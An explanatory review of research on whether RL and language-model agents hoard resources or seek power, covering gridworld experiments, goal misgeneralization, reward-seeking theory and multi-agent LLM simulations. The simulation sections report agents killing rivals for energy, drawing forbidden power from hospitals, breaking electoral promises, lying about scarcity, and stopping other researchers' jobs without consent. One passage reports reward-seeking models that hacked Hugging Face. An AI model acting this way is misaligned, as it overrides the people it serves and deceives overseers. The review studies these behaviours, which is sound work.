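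The physics also affects whether the agent should gather in advance. If trees were so close that it could end up with any amount of wood from zero to nine within the relevant time, starting with wood would add nothing. That time is short in these experiments. Ji and colleagues set the discount factor for this at 0.95, so skills are evaluated by states that are, on average, only 20 steps ahead. At 0.99 the average would be 100 steps, which would leave more time to fetch materials when a skill needed them. They didn't vary the supply of materials, so this is a prediction from how the measure works.

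They did change what counts as control in another world, where a simulated four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 features of the world, including the robot's joints, the robot walked to the centre of the arena, away from the walls. When they measured it only over the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions. The arena and laws of motion were the same, although the robot started from a different place. So the robot's interest in the ball came largely from what the experimenters chose to measure, and the same is probably true of the Crafter agents' interest in wood.

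Another reason for doubt is that exploration may explain much of what the agents achieved. The network's raw score encourages exploration, and Ji and colleagues have to subtract a correction to turn it into an estimate of empowerment. In the main experiments, they phased in the correction. When they applied it from the start, the agents unlocked far fewer achievements, and when they left it out, the agents unlocked more than nine. So the agents did best when their reward was not a proper estimate of empowerment. An agent that tries many things in Crafter may end up collecting materials anyway.

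Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for empowerment could stay in one small area, as long as it could switch between many states there. He proposes a world where limited resources make this behaviour unsustainable, to test whether that keeps agents from getting stuck. An empowerment maximiser in such a world might forage because of the upkeep rule, rather than because its measure counts the resources it carries.

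### Agents that locked up boxes to win at hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is an older but better test of whether agents take control of resources without being rewarded for it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) trained two teams, hiders and seekers, in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. On each step, hiders scored a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers got the opposite score. Agents earned nothing for touching objects. They could lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent of each game.

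The hiders first learned to run away, then to build shelters by pushing boxes into doorways and locking them. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps out of reach before building their shelter. Several hundred million games into training, the seekers learned to get in by using a locked ramp to climb onto a loose box, then moving the box across the arena while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

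The hiders didn't need some of those boxes for the shelter and locked them only to keep them from the seekers. This locking was purely instrumental, and it is power over others in the sense used earlier, because the hiders spent part of their limited preparation time taking away their rivals' options. But the agents' goals were exactly opposed, so anything that hindered the seekers helped the hiders. The result doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals would lock up each other's tools.

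Two physical rules determined which objects were worth controlling. Locks gave the hiders an easy and reliable way to exclude the other team. Without them, a hider would have had to guard each ramp or hide it inside the shelter. The second rule, a quirk of the simulator, let agents push themselves along even while standing on a box. If they could have done so only while touching the ground, loose boxes would have been no threat, and the hiders would have had no reason to lock the spare ones. In another version, hiders exploited a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions to push ramps out of the arena.

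In Neural MMO, many agents search a shared map for food and water and can fight each other. Joseph Suarez and colleagues (2019) varied how many agents trained together, which changed how much food there was per agent. Agents from larger populations explored more of the map, partly because they spread out to avoid competition. They also did better when the researchers later put agents from different populations together. Agents had enough room to respond to crowding by moving elsewhere, which was impossible in the small worlds where agents learned to shoot each other.

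Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied single agents in ForageWorld, where an agent has to explore, remember food patches and survive in a new arena each time. The agents developed organised ways of searching, tracked several facts about each patch and showed signs of planning ahead, although their design did not include planning. These behaviours help an agent find the food it needs. Evidence of hoarding would require agents to return to patches after they had enough food.

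### Keys that no longer opened anything

An agent that learned to gather resources in a poor world might keep gathering in a rich one where it is pointless. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with the agent whose key-collecting Thorstad describes. The agent moved around a maze and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had about twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio.

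In a training maze with three keys and six chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that pursues every key and opens chests along the way does about as well as one that aims only to open chests. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only three keys can be used, but the agent still went after surplus keys.

Langosco and colleagues changed only the relative supply of keys and chests. The physical laws stayed the same, so a key still opened one chest. The agent therefore kept a habit it had learned under scarcity after the scarcity ended. The experiments with Gathering couldn't show this kind of carry-over.

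The agent may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may only have learned to walk towards any key it saw. Both explanations fit its behaviour in this maze, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that valued keys might learn to break open a box that it knew contained one, while an agent with only the reflex would ignore the box until it saw a key. The agent also had no rivals in the maze, so we can't tell whether it would have taken keys from someone else.

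Training can also strengthen a habit that isn't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with success. The paper's first experiment used a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters gave the actions a trait correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same.

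Applied to keys, this suggests why abundance doesn't undo the habit of gathering. Suppose half of an agent's training runs collect three keys and open two chests, and the other half collect one key and open one chest. If training makes each kind of run more common in proportion to the chests it opened, the first kind grows to two thirds of the total, and the average number of keys rises from 2 to about 2.3. Now suppose the agent continues training in a world with plentiful keys, where both kinds of run open one chest. Neither kind has an advantage, so the average stays the same. It falls only if collecting extra keys is penalized. For example, if the runs that collect three keys open one chest while the others open two, an agent that starts with equal shares of each kind drops from an average of 2 keys to about 1.7.

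Langosco and colleagues also ran the CoinRun experiment, in which putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it. Training on a few mazes with many keys might similarly teach the key-collecting agent when to stop, as long as chasing surplus keys reduced its reward there.

The order of training may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence, comparing over 100 training sequences and testing the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salience, or how much a feature of the world stands out, as one influence on how goals generalise. If so, an agent might more easily learn to pursue a brightly coloured key than a resource it can hardly see.

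### Felling trees faster than they grow

An agent can also create the new conditions itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to chop down trees in a world that never reset. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was too unskilled to do much damage, and chopping more trees always brought more reward. As it improved, it cut trees down faster than they could regrow until hardly any were left, and its reward collapsed.

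A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a forest has 40 trees, and each step adds 0.02 new trees per standing tree, plus a tiny fixed amount so that the forest can always grow back. A beginner that fells 0.2 trees per step has no lasting effect, because the forest regrows 0.8. An expert that fells one tree per step removes more than grows back. Regrowth slows as the forest shrinks, and the trees are gone in about 80 steps. The expert could have continued indefinitely by felling only 0.8 trees per step.

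The regrowth rule and the reward stayed the same throughout. For a beginner, chopping as fast as possible and harvesting sustainably called for the same behaviour, so early training gave the agent no reason to learn the difference. The two called for different behaviour only once the agent became more skilled. A rule that is harmless with weak agents is therefore ruinous with strong ones, as it was in the common-pool game.

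Unlike the surplus keys, which did the agent little harm, overharvesting took away nearly all its reward. Because the tree-chopping agent kept learning, the collapse gave it an incentive to change. A designer who stopped training just before then would have had an agent that seemed excellent, with no warning that it was about to overharvest.

A new rule can also end useful behaviour. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents got reward for keeping internal needs satisfied, and the experimenters added an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned them more of the same reward. The reset resembled free energy in the Bit Universe, except that here taking the free option left the agents worse off.

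In the paper's main experiment, a search program adjusted twelve settings of the agents' internal rewards to make the agents as good as possible at the designer's tasks. Among all the rewards it tried, those that made agents like picking things up tended to produce better results. The finding is exploratory, and it may only mean that the tasks required picking things up. But it suggests how gathering could change from an instrumental goal into a final one. If a designer, or evolution, selects for motives that help with a set of tasks, a liking for gathering may be one of them, and the agent would then have it in every later world.

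### Why varied training might favour general strategies

So far, varied training has seemed to protect against bad habits, but it may also favour habits that work in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

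With a fixed amount of computing, training on more worlds leaves less practice in each. Suppose a local habit works in only one world. It succeeds 10 per cent of the time at first, and each practice run in that world closes 1 per cent of the gap between its current success rate and 100 per cent. A general habit also starts at 10 per cent and can never exceed 80 per cent, but practice in any world improves it everywhere. The table compares agents that rely on local habits with agents that rely on a general one.

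| Number of worlds | Local habits, 1,000 runs in total | Local habits, 2,000 runs in total | General habit, either total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 67% | 88% | 80% |
| 100 | 19% | 26% | 80% |

With 1,000 runs, the general habit is better once there are seven or more worlds, but with 2,000 runs, local habits are still better at ten worlds. If practising the general habit in one world didn't improve it in the others, it would reach only 17 per cent in a hundred worlds, slightly less than the local habits.

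*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model that includes more of the process, sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. Training makes reward-seeking more common in a given environment if it currently works better there than the alternative. Each approach improves with use, and both the tendency to seek reward and the skill at doing so can spread to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the dominant approach either because it works better from the start and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or because it improves much faster.

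In this model, more environments help reward-seeking if it works better on average than local skills and carries over at least as well. Enough environments can make up for reward-seeking being rare at first. The number needed grows roughly as a power law with that initial rarity, so if making reward-seeking ten times rarer tripled the number of environments needed, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply the number by about nine.

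The model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about reward. Its author calls this assumption probably unrealistic. A reader objected that the model doesn't account for the training needed to learn a skill. If reward-seeking still needed all the local skills, an agent would have to learn those skills as well as reward-seeking, and training might favour the local skills alone. But training could also favour reward-seeking, because one general strategy may take less training to learn than a hundred local ones.

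### Would gathering spread in the same way?

The main example in this research is reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* notes in a footnote that much of the discussion could apply to other patterns of reasoning that help in a large enough part of training, such as instrumental power-seeking. Neither work tests whether the argument extends to resource-gathering. That inference seems reasonable where most training worlds have storage, scarcity and tasks that use the same materials, because an agent could then apply what it learned about gathering in one world to the next.

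Whether always gathering is a good strategy depends on the mix of physics in the training worlds. Suppose gathering first raises an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points in worlds where supplies are useful, and lowers it by 30 points in worlds where they spoil, attract thieves or stop regrowing. Always gathering then beats never gathering if supplies are useful in more than 60 per cent of worlds. Now suppose another agent checks the rules first, which lowers its chance by 5 points, and gathers only where it helps. It does better than the agent that always gathers if gathering hurts in more than about 17 per cent of worlds.

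Training agents in a thousand worlds with different maps would favour those that always gather wood if wood is useful and storable in every world. Training them in the same number of worlds with different rules for spoilage and regrowth would favour agents that find out whether gathering is worthwhile. By this reasoning, a designer who wants agents to stop when they have enough should vary the physics as well as the maps.

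An agent that seeks reward could also acquire resources without having a habit of gathering them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeker reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on that, so it may behave well while it expects someone to check. Meinke, a co-author of the Apollo framework, thinks reward-seeking explains an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, but that the models worked out that it would help them score well.

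Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI had taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader and some other authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

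Unlike the key-collecting agent, a capable reward-seeker in a maze with more keys than chests would leave the surplus keys alone, because they couldn't raise its score. But if it found that it could raise its score by taking control of the program that counts opened chests, it would have a reason to do so, even though its training in the mazes had not taught it to seek such control.

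## With language-model agents, does the simulated world or the model decide?

The agents that learned to shoot their rivals over apples began with no habits, so their aggression had to come from the world they were trained in. The language models in the simulations below are already trained, and the simulations don't change them. If such an agent kills for food, scarcity has only brought out a response that came from its earlier training.

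A language-model agent's behaviour depends on the model, the wording of the text it reads and the physics of the simulated world. Experimenters often unintentionally change the wording when they change the physics, because a new rule usually needs a new sentence to describe it.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents roam a grid collecting food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a piece of food supplies 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents with 150 units can reproduce, and any agent can give energy to a neighbour or kill one and take its energy. The instructions include these rules but no goal, not even survival.

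In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays put dies after about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills the other at once. Agents can see only the cells around them, so they can't tell whether there is food further away. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared, first with the standard instructions and then with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

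| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Shared | Shared in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only three of the eight models attacked, although all eight faced the same physics. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 aren't small and never attacked.

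The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads exactly match six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and in one of six with the game sentence. If the six attacks were distributed at random among the twelve trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so an effect of the game sentence is plausible but far from certain.

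Masumori and Ikegami think the drop may mean that GPT-4o's aggression came from a real survival instinct, which faded once the model took the situation for a game. It could equally mean that GPT-4o continues whatever kind of story its instructions suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often under both wordings. In early tests, the agents also behaved much the same whether the instructions gave them the option to "attack" or to "attack and kill", so not every change of wording matters.

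The experiment also can't show that hunger caused the attacks, because no matching trial gave the same two agents plenty of food. In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked occasionally.

### Poison on the way to the treasure

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. In a second version, the agents had to cross poison and were told in their instructions that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in five trials out of six. The other four models complied in only two.

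Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as agents putting self-preservation ahead of the task. But setting out doesn't help with the task if the agent expects to die before it reaches the treasure. The models that always complied got only about 7 steps north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died on the way. The test can't show whether an agent that refused was protecting itself for the sake of the task, like Omohundro's chess robot, or simply avoiding death.

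Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a single survival instinct explains the models' behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, yet it mostly refused to cross the poison.

### Taking power from a hospital

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, varied the energy supply more directly. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of energy per turn. The instructions do make survival the goal here. Agents can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give each other energy, or take 10 units from a power grid. The instructions call the grid forbidden and warn that using it harms people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

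At the lowest of the three supply levels, everyone survives if each agent draws 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two levels, agents start with enough energy to survive without taking anything. Five of the eleven models used the grid significantly more when energy was scarce: o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 72B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which hardly used it at any level. Grid use didn't change significantly for the other six.

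Mohammadi and Yavari also added moral directives to the instructions. The table shows the average number of times the four agents used the grid per run.

| Model and instructions | Lowest supply | Highest supply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, standard | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, moral directives | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard | about 36 | about 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, moral directives | 8.5 | 2.7 |
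| Claude 3.5 Haiku, standard | near 0 | near 0 |

Four agents need only 52 units between them to last 13 turns. At the highest supply, where they needed nothing from the grid, the Qwen agents took about 197 units from it at the expense of hospitals. This is hoarding in the strict sense, and scarcity can't explain it, although scarcity did raise the total to about 313.

The effect of the moral directives depended on the energy supply. They cut Qwen's use of the grid by about 90 per cent when energy was plentiful but by only a third when it was scarce. For Gemini, the cuts were about 90 per cent when energy was plentiful and 75 per cent when it was scarce. A designer who tested Qwen only with plentiful energy would have greatly overestimated the directives' effect under scarcity.

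A different method worked better for Qwen under scarcity. Each agent had a "guilt" level that rose when it used the grid, and once the level was high enough, the program told the agent that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends. A similar "satisfaction" system rewarded cooperation. With both, the Qwen agents used the grid 6.9 times per run at the lowest supply, and 3.9 times if they also kept a memory of feeling guilty. Mohammadi and Yavari describe this as self-regulation through simulated emotion. But the model itself didn't change, and the program conveyed the guilt only in a sentence it gave the agent after the agent had used the grid, so this too was an effect of wording.

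### Fewer jobs, and a reason to donate

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents use energy to think. An agent that writes *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) with a model of *S* billion parameters uses 0.015 × *T* × √*S* units, so 2,000 tokens use 60 units with a 4-billion-parameter model and 90 with a 9-billion-parameter one. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, which serve as jobs. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

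Hansen and colleagues ran five small open models together for 30 rounds, five times for each set of rules. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds, whether there were twelve jobs per round or six. Of the two larger models, Qwen3-8B lasted about 9 rounds with six jobs instead of 14 with twelve, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7 instead of 5. With fewer jobs, agents also used less energy per round, partly because they reasoned less about which job to pick. Halving the jobs made income scarcer, but it may also have reduced how much energy agents used.

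In a separate test, agents could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when agents were competing. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because saboteurs gained no energy from it, whereas in Gathering an agent that removed its rival could eat the rival's apples. There were also twelve jobs for five agents, so they had little reason to fight over any one job.

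Donations required both a particular goal and a particular physics. Hansen and colleagues compared the standard world, where the larger models regularly ran out of energy, with one where every model used the same amount of energy per token and none ran out.

| Stated goal | Larger models run out | No agent runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own energy | No donations | No donations |
| Maximise the group's energy | Up to 29% of an agent's actions | No donations |

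The most generous model, Gemma4-E4B, ran out of energy in two of the five cooperative runs but in none of the competitive ones.

### How agents stay alive in Zhang and Shang's world

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, went furthest in separating the consequences of a rule from the words that describe it. Six identical agents, based on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, live in a world for up to 25 days. Each starts with 38 units of energy. Its energy at the end of a day is

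E′ = E − 0.08 × (calls to its model) − 3 + pay for solved tasks + energy received − energy given

If the result is zero or less, the agent is permanently eliminated. Agents can create energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks. There are three tasks each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an agent can work only on a task assigned to it. Agents can also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. No energy is lost when it is given, unlike when it is stolen in Jha and colleagues' world.

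In the main experiment, an agent called its model about 23 times a day, which used almost 5 units of energy, so its starting energy would last about eight days. Solving the middle task would add four or five days. But the tasks were hard, and across twelve worlds the agents solved only 62 and earned 944 units, about 79 per world. Keeping a world's six agents going for 25 days would have taken roughly 500 units beyond their starting energy. The average agent lasted 11 days.

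Even so, agents in these worlds made 86 gifts of energy, averaging 1.6 units. Of these, 34 went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. In an earlier trial without tasks, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything. Zhang and Shang conclude that energy accounts, elections and a way to make transfers weren't enough to produce exchange without productive work. However, the trial covered only one world, and all six agents died because they reached a limit on calls to their models while they still had energy. They may have given nothing because extra energy wouldn't have helped.

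### An office with power and an office without

The main experiment compared two kinds of elected leader. In six worlds, the winner became an allocator who assigned the day's tasks. In the other six, the winner was a figurehead with the same title, and the program assigned the tasks at random. The campaigns and voting procedures were the same in both groups.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the tasks agents had received so far and one for their current energy. Real power to allocate raised this measure by 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds. Only ten of the 400 ways to rearrange the worlds' labels within each model family would give an average difference at least this large. Most of the increase was in energy inequality, which counts dead agents as having no energy. Tasks were distributed only slightly less equally, although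 allocators assigned more work to themselves.

Allocators also made the worlds run better in some ways. There were fewer days without assigned work, and the longest time any agent went without a task was shorter.

Candidates in the allocator worlds made ten promises of tasks in return for support, while those in the figurehead worlds made none. In one case, an agent offered another a task slot for its vote, won, and gave all three tasks to other agents. It later admitted in a message that it had broken its promise. Agents could become leader in both kinds of world, but votes were worth trading for only where leaders could assign tasks.

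### What happened when energy became symbolic

Zhang and Shang then changed the allocator worlds in three ways, using four new worlds for each change. They removed the instruction to survive, though agents could still die. They replaced political words with neutral symbols but kept the powers that went with them. They made energy symbolic, so that agents could still see and transfer it but running out had no effect.

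The two wording changes had little effect on most of the measured outcomes. In the GPT worlds, agents made about 20 transfers per world with the original instructions, about 17 without the instruction to survive, and about 21 with neutral symbols. When energy became symbolic, transfers across both model families fell from 41 to 1, and gifts that kept another agent alive fell from 12 to none.

Chance could have a large effect on these comparisons. The two GPT worlds with the original rules had 12 loans, while the GPT worlds with any of the three changes had none. Renaming political offices is unlikely to stop lending, so the two original worlds probably had unusually many loans. The result for transfers is more reliable because transfers stayed common under both changes of wording.

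Agents kept competing for work when energy was symbolic, although they no longer needed the pay to survive. The four worlds with symbolic energy had 89 contested elections, 36 promises of tasks and five completed exchanges of votes for tasks. The table shows how the average world changed in each model family.

| Change per world when energy became symbolic | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | −19.5 | −0.5 |
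| Gifts that kept an agent alive | −6 | 0 |
| Promises of tasks | 0 | +13.5 |
| Votes exchanged for tasks | 0 | +1.5 |
| Longest time an agent went without work (days) | +5 | +2.5 |

The two halves of the finding come from different models. The GPT agents stopped giving, while the DeepSeek agents, which had hardly given anything before, made more promises. Exclusion from work grew in both. Some of this growth is due to longer lives, because nobody died in the symbolic worlds and an agent that lives for 25 days can go without work for longer than one that lives for 11. Longer lives also allow more promises, but the number of promises quadrupled while lifespans only roughly doubled.

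The fall in support fits the structural view well, since agents stopped passing energy around once it had no use. The view is less able to explain why they kept competing for tasks when they didn't need the work to stay alive. They may have valued a rising energy score for its own sake, as the key-collecting agent may have valued keys. Or they may have treated the tasks as their job, since language models get so much training in solving tasks.

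### When one agent can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power over a common-pool resource itself, whereas the allocator controlled who could earn energy. Four agents share a stock of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining stock doubles, up to 120 units, but it collapses if fewer than 12 are left. Agents can normally take at most 30 units each. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains.

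In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If all four agents take 15 units each round, each earns 20, and the remaining 60 units double back to 120 for the next round. Each agent then earns 240 over the game. A king who takes all 75 units left by the others in the first round earns 25 and ends the game, so taking everything earns more than taking 15 only in the last round.

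The table shows the percentage of games that lasted all 12 rounds. Each model played five games under each set of rules. In the last column, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the stock.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
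| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving one agent more power generally led to earlier collapse, but the point at which games started to fail depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of five other models Borah tested, also kept the stock alive in every game with a king. The role names changed along with the rules, from citizens to workers and a boss or peasants and a king, so the table alone can't show how much of the effect came from the rules.

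Failure to understand the rules doesn't explain the collapses. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. But as king, it took about 96 per cent of what the others left, and the stock collapsed after one round, which hurt the king as well as everyone else. In the games Borah shows in detail where the stock survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is roughly what the payoffs reward.

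### Capacity per agent and the layout of a report

The same agent design can help or harm a group depending on how much of a resource is available per agent. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six agents at a time. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, using varied models and letting agents adapt made overload more common than it was in a baseline where each agent tossed a weighted coin. The same features almost eliminated overload when the resource could serve more agents than that.

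In the version where agents formed groups, they typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents acting together overload a resource that serves two but not one that serves four. However, the models were not given the capacity. They only predicted demand, and a separate program turned each prediction into a chance of acting. Johnson measured congestion, which can occur without any agent trying to get more than its share.

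Congestion can also arise when much stronger models read the same text. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to finish before a deadline. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could process six jobs per round. Server B could always process two. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after the server had recovered.

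In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, and the agents learned that a request to server A had just succeeded. When their instructions described how server A could recover, all nine agents based on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in each of 24 groups. Six jobs finished and server B went unused, although no agent was trying to shut the others out. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, while its chance at A was two in three. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests across the servers.

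The layout of the report had an even larger effect. Before any agent had succeeded at A, and with the same description of how it could recover, the Haiku agents tried A 1 per cent of the time when the report was compact. They tried it 99 per cent of the time when a longer report gave the same capacities but labelled them as delayed and dated each server separately. The servers worked identically in both cases. An experimenter who used only one layout might have concluded that the model was very cautious about unproven resources, or very bold, depending on the layout.

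### Changing the model and keeping the world

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared recent models in a setting close to real office work. Between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs for them overnight, and the agents share a token budget that is too small to run all the jobs. Any agent can stop or shrink any job, including other researchers' jobs.

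Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped other researchers' jobs, or shrank them to nothing, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without asking or telling anyone. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Inactivity doesn't explain the difference between the two Claude models. Many agents in the larger teams never acted, and so couldn't interfere, but the Opus teams completed more than twice as much valuable work as the Sonnet teams. A Claude model judged whether the agents had consent, so these counts could be biased.

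These takeovers resemble power-seeking more closely than most of the behaviour in these simulations, because the agents reduced what others could do with a shared resource. They usually coincided with better results for the group. When the budget can't cover every job, stopping an unimportant one frees tokens for others. Paliskara and colleagues still regard the takeovers as undesirable, since a researcher would wake up to find a job stopped.

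*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) varies the language model in a much larger world. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for moving, talking, trading, voting and committing crimes. Agents die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The written rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nothing enforces them.

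| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports 180 crimes in the Grok town. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so they must have died by running out of energy. They didn't secure even what they needed to live, which is the opposite of power-seeking.

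Agents also acquired resources by lying about scarcity. Some told others that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's accounts showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude town's ten agents lived for all 15 days, so its rate was about 0.12 cases per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 for the short-lived Grok agents. Dishonest acquisition therefore occurred even in the town with no crimes, since agents could lie in ordinary speech without any special tool.

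Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions in a town of their own, but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the neighbours' behaviour restrained the Grok agents, though chance and the agents' individual roles may also have mattered. When Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town with only Grok agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), identical runs varied widely, and one agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend committed most of the crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times with broadly similar results, but their figures come from one run per town, with cheaper versions of each company's models.

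### Model, wording or physics?

The choice of model often mattered more than the supply of resources. In DECIDE-SIM, models at the same supply level ranged from almost no use of the grid to about 36 uses per run, while scarcity raised Qwen's use from about 20 to 31. But the size of each effect depends on how widely the tested models and supply levels varied. Mohammadi and Yavari compared eleven very different models, but all three of their supply levels left enough for everyone to survive. If some agents had been bound to die, more models might have changed their behaviour.

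Many of the models in the 2025 studies are out of date, so their individual scores are poor guides to current ones. But results still depend on the model and the wording. In two experiments with 2026 models, GPT, Qwen and Claude agents behaved differently in the shared budget, and the report's layout affected the results. Neither experiment tested what those models do when they are about to starve.

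Some of the most striking behaviour in these worlds did not benefit the agents. The Qwen agents took nearly four times the energy they needed to survive, from a source they knew to be harmful. Kings emptied a stock that would have yielded them almost ten times as much if they had shared it. Agents competed for work whose pay had stopped mattering. The theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares concern agents that acquire things because they are useful, so they don't predict this behaviour or that of the GPT-5-mini agents that let themselves run down. Working out what a world makes useful therefore gives only a first guess at what an agent built on a pretrained model will do.

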